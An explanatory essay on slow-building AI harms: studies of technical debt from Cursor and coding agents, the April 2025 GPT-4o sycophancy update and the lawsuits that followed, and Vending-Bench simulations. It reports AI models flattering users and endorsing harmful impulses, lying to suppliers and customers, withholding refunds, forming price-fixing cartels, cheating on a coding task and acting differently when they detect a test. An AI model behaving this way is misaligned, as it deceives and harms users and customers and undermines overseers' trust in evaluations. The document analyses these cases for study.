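Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), He, Miller and colleagues studied 806 open-source GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They found these projects by searching for configuration files that Cursor users can save with their code, and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date.

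Growing projects collect more code and more problems even without Cursor, so comparing each project only before and after adoption would be misleading. The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, comparing the changes in projects that adopted Cursor with the changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not. Suppose that warnings about possible faults rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in a project that adopts Cursor, and from 1,000 to 1,150 in similar projects that don't. The adopter would probably have reached 1,150 without Cursor, so the estimated effect is an increase of about 30% (1,500/1,150).

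The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same path if nobody had adopted Cursor. The researchers chose comparison projects in the same programming language with similar recent activity, and checked that the groups had not already diverged before adoption. These steps make the assumption more plausible, but some teams may still have adopted Cursor because they were about to start a big new feature.

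In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but the effects on quality lasted longer. Static analysis, which checks code for likely problems without running it, produced 30% more warnings on average. Complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both were still higher six months after adoption.

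Much of this increase came from projects having more code. After the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. Cursor's users may therefore have created most kinds of problems at the usual rate per line while writing code much faster.

### How much the debt slows later work

He and colleagues also estimated how debt affects the following month's work. In simplified form, their model is

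L = K × A × C^(−0.718)

Here L is the number of lines added next month, and C is the complexity of the code. A is 2.84 for a project that uses Cursor and 1 otherwise. K covers everything else in the model, such as the project's size.

Doubling the complexity multiplies L by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, so the project adds 39% fewer lines. A similar formula for warnings has an exponent of −0.588, so doubling the warnings cuts the lines added by about a third. (The paper prints falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from these coefficients.)

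Suppose a project would add 1,000 lines a month without Cursor:

| Complexity, compared with the same project without Cursor | Lines added per month with Cursor |
|---|---|
| The same | 2,840 |
| 42% higher | 2,210 |
| Twice as high | 1,730 |
| 4.3 times as high | 1,000 |

At the measured 42% increase in complexity, debt removes about a third of the extra lines. Cancelling the whole gain would take more than four times the complexity. Debt can therefore slow a project down, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the gain disappeared within two months. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Projects kept a gain in speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which supports this explanation, although people may edit those files mostly in busy months.

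The evidence that Cursor added technical debt depends on the statistical method, so it is weaker than the evidence that Cursor briefly sped up work. When the researchers repeated the analysis with another standard method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters, they still found an increase in lines added but no significant increase in warnings or complexity. The second method is less precise when the monthly groups are small, as many were, so it may have missed a real effect.

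### Agents that write whole features

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which can write a whole feature and submit it for approval. In 401 projects, an agent was the first AI tool to leave any trace. Another 117 projects had already used an AI editor. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant:

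| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Across the two groups of agent users, warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by roughly 39%. The gains in speed came mainly in projects that had not used an AI tool before. Six months later, those projects were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected, so added complexity does not always wipe out the gain that soon.

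Output rose briefly in projects that already used an AI editor. By the sixth month, these projects added an estimated 61% fewer lines than the researchers would have expected without agents. That estimate is uncertain because the comparison group had only 73 projects. Complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent contribution, so agents may not have caused all of the increase in complexity.

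### Warnings are a proxy too

Neither study directly measured how hard the code was to change. A warning may point to a serious fault or to a badly named variable. Hao He and colleagues sorted a sample of about 195,000 warnings and found that breaches of naming conventions increased most after projects adopted Cursor, from 12 to 33 new warnings per project per month. Logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and security problems from 1.8 to 3.8. Confusing names slow readers down, but 20 of them may do less harm than one security hole.

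Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, since a good programmer may solve a problem by deleting code. A fall in lines added could mean that technical debt is slowing a team down, or that the team has started to reduce it.

Open-source volunteers can stop using a tool they dislike, while a company may require its staff to keep using it. Companies may also insist on reviews that catch bad code earlier. The Cursor data end in August 2025, and the tools and how people use them have changed a lot since then.

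### A trial that found no slowdown

A better test is to give AI-assisted code to another developer and time the next change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did this with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. First, 76 of them added a feature to a web application for finding recipes, about half with AI assistants. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting programs to the other 75, who added another feature without AI.

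Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The trial is good evidence against a very large slowdown, but it doesn't rule out one of about 20%. The finished code was of nearly the same quality, scoring 8.49 out of 10 for the AI group and 8.44 for the other. Those scores come from CodeHealth, a measure sold by CodeScene, where Borg works.

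This result is better evidence than the warning counts of whether AI-assisted code is harder to work with, because it comes from timing real people as they changed the code. But each program went through only two changes, and technical debt is supposed to build up over many. The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent. A developer who reads and corrects each suggestion may leave much cleaner code than one who approves a finished feature.

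There was one hint of how trouble might build up. The second developer made overly complex sections of code worse in 55% of the AI-assisted programs and 31% of the others, typically by adding another condition to a search function. But developers also cleaned up such sections more often in the AI-assisted programs (20% compared with 9%).

### Agents that have to live with their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its existing code without seeing the tests or its earlier conversation. SpecBench, by contrast, gave agents the full specification at the start.

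One problem was to build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covered only Python programs, the second added two languages, and the fifth added another three. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python finished the first stage easily but needed laborious rewrites later.

The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.) They first gave each function a weight:

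weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Each "if" in a function usually adds a path. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and nine functions with 2 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones weigh 2 × √25 = 10 each, so erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

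That is close to the average of 68% for the agents' programs, compared with 34% for 473 human-run projects. Erosion increased over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, and the share of stages in which the program met the basic requirements fell from 65% to 36%. This looks like the effect of technical debt, but later stages may also be inherently harder, and every extra feature gives an agent more code to read. To separate these causes, researchers could give some agents a clean version of the program halfway through and see whether the remaining stages became cheaper. *SlopCodeBench* never replaced the agents' code, because it was designed to make them build on their own earlier decisions.

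The agents also had no human reviewer, whereas 89.8% of the practising developers surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. A survey can't show how much technical debt those checks prevent.

Newer models did not always write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7. All of these models have since been replaced. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned comparison with human work over many releases, in which agents would redo old fixes in established projects to compare how quickly technical debt grows.

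### Preventing the debt or paying it back

Agents might create less debt if developers told them what good code looks like. When Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid, average erosion fell by 34% to 58%, but with two of the models, quality still declined from the first stage to the last. The list also raised costs, and the agents fully solved slightly fewer stages.

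Many projects keep such instructions in a file that agents read before they start, with rules such as always giving constants a name. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares projects from the agent study that had such files with those that didn't. Where an agent was the first AI tool, both groups gained speed, but complexity rose by 27% in projects with instruction files and 53% in projects without. Warnings rose by 14% and 24% respectively.

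This would be a very easy remedy if the files caused the difference, but the evidence for that is weak. Only 3.8% of the projects with files had committed one before the month they adopted the agent. Teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully or pay for better models. The gap could also be due to chance, since the difference between the two complexity estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error if they are treated as independent. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

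Agents could also clean up code later by refactoring it, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs twice, once on its own and once with a tool that listed problems and gave a CodeHealth score. A refactoring counted as a success if the program still passed its tests and its CodeHealth score went up. The tool raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, but the agent used three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

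The tool helped least on programs with the most technical debt. It lowered the success rate for C++ programs that scored below about 5 out of 10 and Python programs that scored below about 7, because the agent attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. The researchers also judged the agent by the same score it was raising, and its changes sometimes introduced new problems, such as parts of a program that depended too heavily on one another. The experiment used a small open model on single files. A stronger agent might do much better, but a large company system would be much harder to clean up.

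Messy code may still create extra work even if people stop reading it and leave it to future agents. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, agents that reviewed unhealthy code took more turns and read more text, without making more comments. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

### How a slow loss differs from a crash

Suppose an AI tool cuts the time to build a feature from 10 hours to 8, but each feature makes all later ones take 1% longer. A pilot of 10 features takes 84 hours instead of 100 and looks like a success. The 24th feature takes slightly more than 10 hours. By the end of the 45th, the team has spent more time in total than it would have without the tool.

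The tenth feature in the pilot took 8.7 hours, which was already a sign of the problem. A team that plotted its times could have seen the trend and extended it, but real features vary so much in difficulty that a 9% increase is easy to miss. Running more ten-feature pilots would make the trend clearer, but only a longer pilot could show whether it continues. An investor in Capital Decimation Partners would have had no such trend to plot, because income from selling crash insurance does not shrink gradually before a crash.

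Technical debt is also easier to recover from than a crash. A team can stop adding to it at any time and clean up some of the existing code, whereas a fund that has lost its clients' money can't undo the loss. Code that nobody changes again causes no further delays, so a quick and messy prototype can be a good decision if the team actually throws it away.

However, a team whose work gets 1% slower with each feature may never be forced to act, as it would be after a crash. The person who saved the time may also be gone by the time the work slows down. In an open-source project, a volunteer can submit an agent's feature in an afternoon and never return, and the maintainers then have to work around it for years.

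## The GPT-4o update that users liked in trials

A chatbot can gradually harm the people who confide in it, much as technical debt gradually slows down the people who work on a program. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version had done well in tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone because it was too flattering.

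Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often by exploiting quirks in the people who judge the answers. Some sycophancy is fairly harmless, such as praise for a dull poem. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

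### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user. It also added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

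Harmless changes can combine in this way when training rewards a weighted average of several scores. In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
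| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to a starting weight of 20%, the candid reply still scores higher after either change alone. After both, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

### What the tests measured

Before release, the combined model also did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

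OpenAI then ran an A/B trial, giving some users the new version and comparing them with users who kept the old one. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use ChatGPT. The results were favourable.

The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which they did not name. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

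The decision is understandable because the testers' vague impression looks like weak evidence beside the votes of many users. But the users were judging whether they liked a reply, while the testers were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, but it would not have shown whether their approval was warranted.

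### How every reply can please a user who ends up worse off

Consider a man who has quarrelled with his sister:

1. He describes the quarrel to ChatGPT. A candid reply would ask how his sister might see it, but he gets a flattering one that takes his side.
2. He clicks thumbs-up straight away, when he knows how the reply makes him feel but not what will come of it.
3. The developer trains the model on many such clicks, so it becomes more likely to take the user's side.
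4. He comes back most evenings and gets more of the same. After three weeks he is certain he was right and has not called her.
5. By the end of the year they no longer speak. No button records this, and he may never connect it with replies that each seemed helpful.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its reward model would have the problem described earlier for strong optimization, but here even a model that predicted the man's clicks perfectly would reward the wrong reply.

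An A/B trial that lasts a week or two ends before the quarrel becomes permanent. It also doesn't measure the effect on the sister, who may never have used ChatGPT. If the man talks to ChatGPT more because he has lost her company, the trial records that harm as higher usage, which counts in the new version's favor.

Longer trials would help, but rare harms are hard to detect when they also happen for other reasons. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 users have a serious mental health crisis in an ordinary month, and a more flattering model raises that to 11. In a month-long trial with 20,000 people in each group, the company should expect about 20 crises with the old version and 22 with the new one. Chance alone would typically shift the difference by six or seven. The company would need about 840,000 people in each group for the expected difference to be twice the typical chance variation. It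 would also need a way to find out who had a crisis, because it couldn't tell that from clicks.

OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. At that scale, the same small increase would mean about 50,000 extra crises a month. The payments company in the earlier example could recognize its $2 million errors when they happened, but a chatbot company would see 550,000 crises a month instead of 500,000, with nothing to identify the extra ones.

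### Experiments with flattering assistants

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides direct evidence that people can prefer replies that make them behave worse. The researchers first found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, in which some participants got sycophantic replies and others did not. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

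Participants who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the model's competence and integrity more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore have picked the sycophantic one.

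The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they read the replies, so they don't show how many relationships suffered. Some participants with real conflicts may have been right to stand firm. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to decide which model is better for people.

More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic replies. Participants recognized the increase in sycophancy. They rated neutral or affirmative replies higher in quality than critical ones, but their ratings fell once the replies became sycophantic. The fall was somewhat smaller in some relationship conflicts. Perceived warmth generally peaked with affirmative replies, which supported the user but kept some balance, and in most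 conditions it declined as replies became more sycophantic.

The two studies are compatible if people like being told they are right but dislike obvious flattery. The 2025 experiments suggest that endorsing someone's behaviour in a calm, reasonable tone is enough to change what they intend to do. If so, user ratings offer some protection against obvious flattery but very little against quiet agreement. A developer who relies on the ratings might even end up with the most persuasive amount of agreement.

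### The lawsuits

Users, families and state governments have sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. Most of these allegations concern the design of ChatGPT or GPT-4o over months or years, rather than the April update. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists seven suits in California state courts, with claims including negligence and wrongful death.

Lawyers for Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, write in an amended complaint filed by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) that ChatGPT was useful to him for nearly two years. They allege that it then changed without warning and in May 2025 drew him into delusions that caused severe financial and emotional harm. OpenAI had removed the update by the end of April, so if the allegation is true, restoring the older version did not remove the danger.

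Other plaintiffs also blame the general design. In another complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Jacob Irwin's lawyers allege that a sycophantic ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder that put him in psychiatric hospitals for 63 days. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of a man who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep users talking and to become an irreplaceable confidant.

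The update could not have caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, almost two weeks before the update was released. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) mentions his death together with the update's withdrawal, but his family's case depends on how earlier versions behaved. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update made this much worse.

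Florida, the first state to sue, refers to the update. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the June 2026 complaint from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs quotes OpenAI's admission about overly supportive replies. The complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is often the right answer. Most of the complaint concerns ChatGPT generally, including its alleged role in mass shootings and its collection of children's data.

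In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, published by the Iowa Attorney General, state attorneys general wrote that sycophantic and delusional answers had harmed people with no previous vulnerability as well as children and people with mental illness. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) lists sycophancy among the subpoena's subjects. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

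Eight states then sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. They mainly allege that OpenAI presented harmful products as safe, especially for children. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

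The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust and hold attention. This goes further than OpenAI's own account, which admits that the company gave too much weight to short-term approval and failed to catch the flattery that resulted. The same model could come from a mistake or a deliberate choice, so its behaviour alone cannot show what OpenAI intended.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that, according to the company, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average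 gives little information about the users most at risk, because it would still be under 15 minutes if 99 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and one spent eight hours.

In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That shooting also happened before the update.

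Texas sued OpenAI on October 23 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes allegations that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. California sued in November over safeguards in AI development, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). By then at least 11 states had sued OpenAI, but not all of them over flattery, let alone over one update.

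### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. That rule would have applied to the decision it got wrong in April. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

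Most of these steps make flattering replies easier to notice before release, but they do less to measure what happens to users afterwards. OpenAI also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback, which comes closer, but satisfaction is still a proxy. The man who has stopped speaking to his sister may be very satisfied with the chatbot that agreed with him, and someone with a delusion may be very satisfied with a chatbot that supports it.

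When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% in its own tests, which used prompts designed to provoke them. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. People can miss a model for good reasons, such as its style or its skill at a particular task, but the episode shows how much commercial pressure a company can face when it replaces a model that people find warm.

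### Whether this was a latent failure

OpenAI recognized the flattering tone as a problem three days after the release began and had restored the old version by about the fifth day. The fault was easier to spot than in most of the other cases because anyone could read a reply and see that it was absurd.

A few days of bad advice could have led some users to stop a treatment or leave a job, and the harm might take months to appear. Lawsuit counts can't establish how often this happened, because people sue over the worst outcomes and often blame a much longer period of use. Because the update started and ended suddenly, researchers could compare users' conversations before, during and after it to see how the replies changed. But five days is too short to measure the effects of years of milder flattery.

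Milder flattery is the better candidate for a latent failure. It existed before the update, may have remained after the withdrawal, and can raise the ratings that developers use to judge their models. To find out whether it does lasting harm, a company could randomly assign consenting adults either a more agreeable or a less agreeable assistant for a year, with safeguards for anyone who became unwell. The company would need to ask participants, and ideally people close to them, about the participants' health, work and relationships.

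## A simulated shop where dishonesty raised profit

Even a year-long trial misses costs that arrive later or fall on people whose outcomes it doesn't measure. Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI safety startup Andon Labs, illustrates both problems. An AI agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026, partly by withholding refunds and lying to suppliers. In a separate version of the test with competing agents, it organized a cartel.

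### The rules of the simulation

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine spot in San Francisco. It looks for wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

The first version, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), tested whether agents could keep doing simple tasks well over a long period, and often they couldn't. The second version adds suppliers that cheat or go out of business, late deliveries, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

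The instructions tell the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year". They also state that only the final balance counts, so unsold stock and a supplier's goodwill are worth nothing on the last day.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 did

*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reported that Opus 4.6 ended the year with an average of $8,017.59, 46% more than the previous record of $5,478.16, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

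Opus 4.6 saved some money by not paying refunds. Inc., a business magazine, reports that the agent offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In another case, it told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes the agent's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had "saved hundreds of dollars". Even if it saved $900, that would be only about a third of its lead over Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the lead must have come from elsewhere.

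Lies to suppliers may have been worth more. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but the agent had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. The agent also made up quotes from competitors of $0.50 to $0.80 for a bag of chips.

In the arena, it persuaded all three rival agents to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for bottled water. Futurism quotes its reaction, "My pricing coordination worked!" The agent also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a rival that badly needed stock.

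Arena customers nearly always buy from the cheapest machine, which makes a cartel very profitable. Suppose four machines sell the same drink to 40 customers a day, and each drink costs the sellers $1. If all four charge $2.50, each sells 10 drinks and makes $15 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.40 wins all 40 customers and makes $56 a day until the others follow. If the price war ends at $1.20, each agent makes $2 a day. The cartel therefore earns each agent an extra $13 a day and costs the customers an extra $52 a day in total.

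### What the bank balance leaves out

The simulation does penalize bad business. Customers buy less when prices are too high, an empty machine earns nothing, and money sent to a fraudulent supplier is lost. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a later Claude model lost more than $9,000 to a supplier selling an overpriced "membership".

The simulation's published rules contain no penalty for a bad reputation, no way for a cheated customer to sue, and no competition authority that might investigate a cartel. Sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. Arena agents do, however, have a tool for reporting a rival's unfair behaviour. Opus 4.8 considered the risk of being reported, decided that the rules did not forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

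A real shop that refused a valid refund would risk a penalty. Let p be the chance that a refusal leads to a fine of F dollars. Refusing to pay the $3.50 refund makes money on average only if

3.50 > p × F

If the fine is $500 (an invented figure), refusing stops being profitable when p reaches 3.50/500, or 0.7%, which is about one fine per 143 refusals. In a simulation without fines, p is zero, so refusing is always profitable.

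A simulation that includes penalties can still end before they arrive. Suppose the shop refuses 100 such refunds, spread evenly over the year, and each refusal has a 1% chance of leading to a $500 fine six months later. The shop saves $350 but should expect $500 in fines, so it loses $150 on average. But fines for refusals in the second half of the year arrive after the test is over, so the score includes only $250 of the expected fines and shows an average gain of $100. There is a 61% chance that no fine arrives before the end and the whole $350 looks like profit.

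That result resembles a clean record from selling crash insurance before any crash has happened. The same four conditions would hold in a real shop: someone measures the steady gain, the later loss goes unmeasured, the reward comes before the loss, and other people bear much of the loss.

### Whether the instructions caused the dishonesty

One objection is that Andon Labs got ruthless behavior because it asked for it. People who discussed the results in 2026 quoted an even blunter instruction, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A person might lie in a board game with such rules and still be honest at work.

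The instructions probably matter, but models given the same goal behaved very differently. The figures below are average balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
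| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied, proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never joined a cartel |

In the September report, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were its old distributor's prices. Yet it considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times.

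GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, but this doesn't show that lying is useless, because Astra may simply be better at business. The Claude models are hard to compare for a similar reason. Opus 4.8 lied less than its predecessors and also earned less. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) cites Andon Labs' explanation that Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that this training had contributed to the dishonesty. Removing it could have made the model both more honest and easier for others to cheat, even if honesty itself barely reduced its earnings. To measure how much lying adds to profit, researchers could run one model many times with the usual instructions and many times with an added instruction to be honest, then compare the balances.

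Cartels did not guarantee success either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing. It finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5, which accepted none. In the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten.

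### Whether the agents knew it was a simulation

An agent may see no reason to pay customers if it can tell they are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In Sky News's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin said that current models have a good grasp of when people are training or testing them.

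Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a programming task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task, but it suggests that a test can understate misconduct as well as exaggerate it.

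Fable 5.2 was suspicious in the vending simulation too. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the model recalled details from the original research paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Its balance may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

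Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the results for this effect.

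### What happened in real shops

Real shops run by agents have so far lost money mainly because the agents were gullible and forgetful. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend that Anthropic described as a logical next step after the simulation. Employees talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. At another vending machine, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

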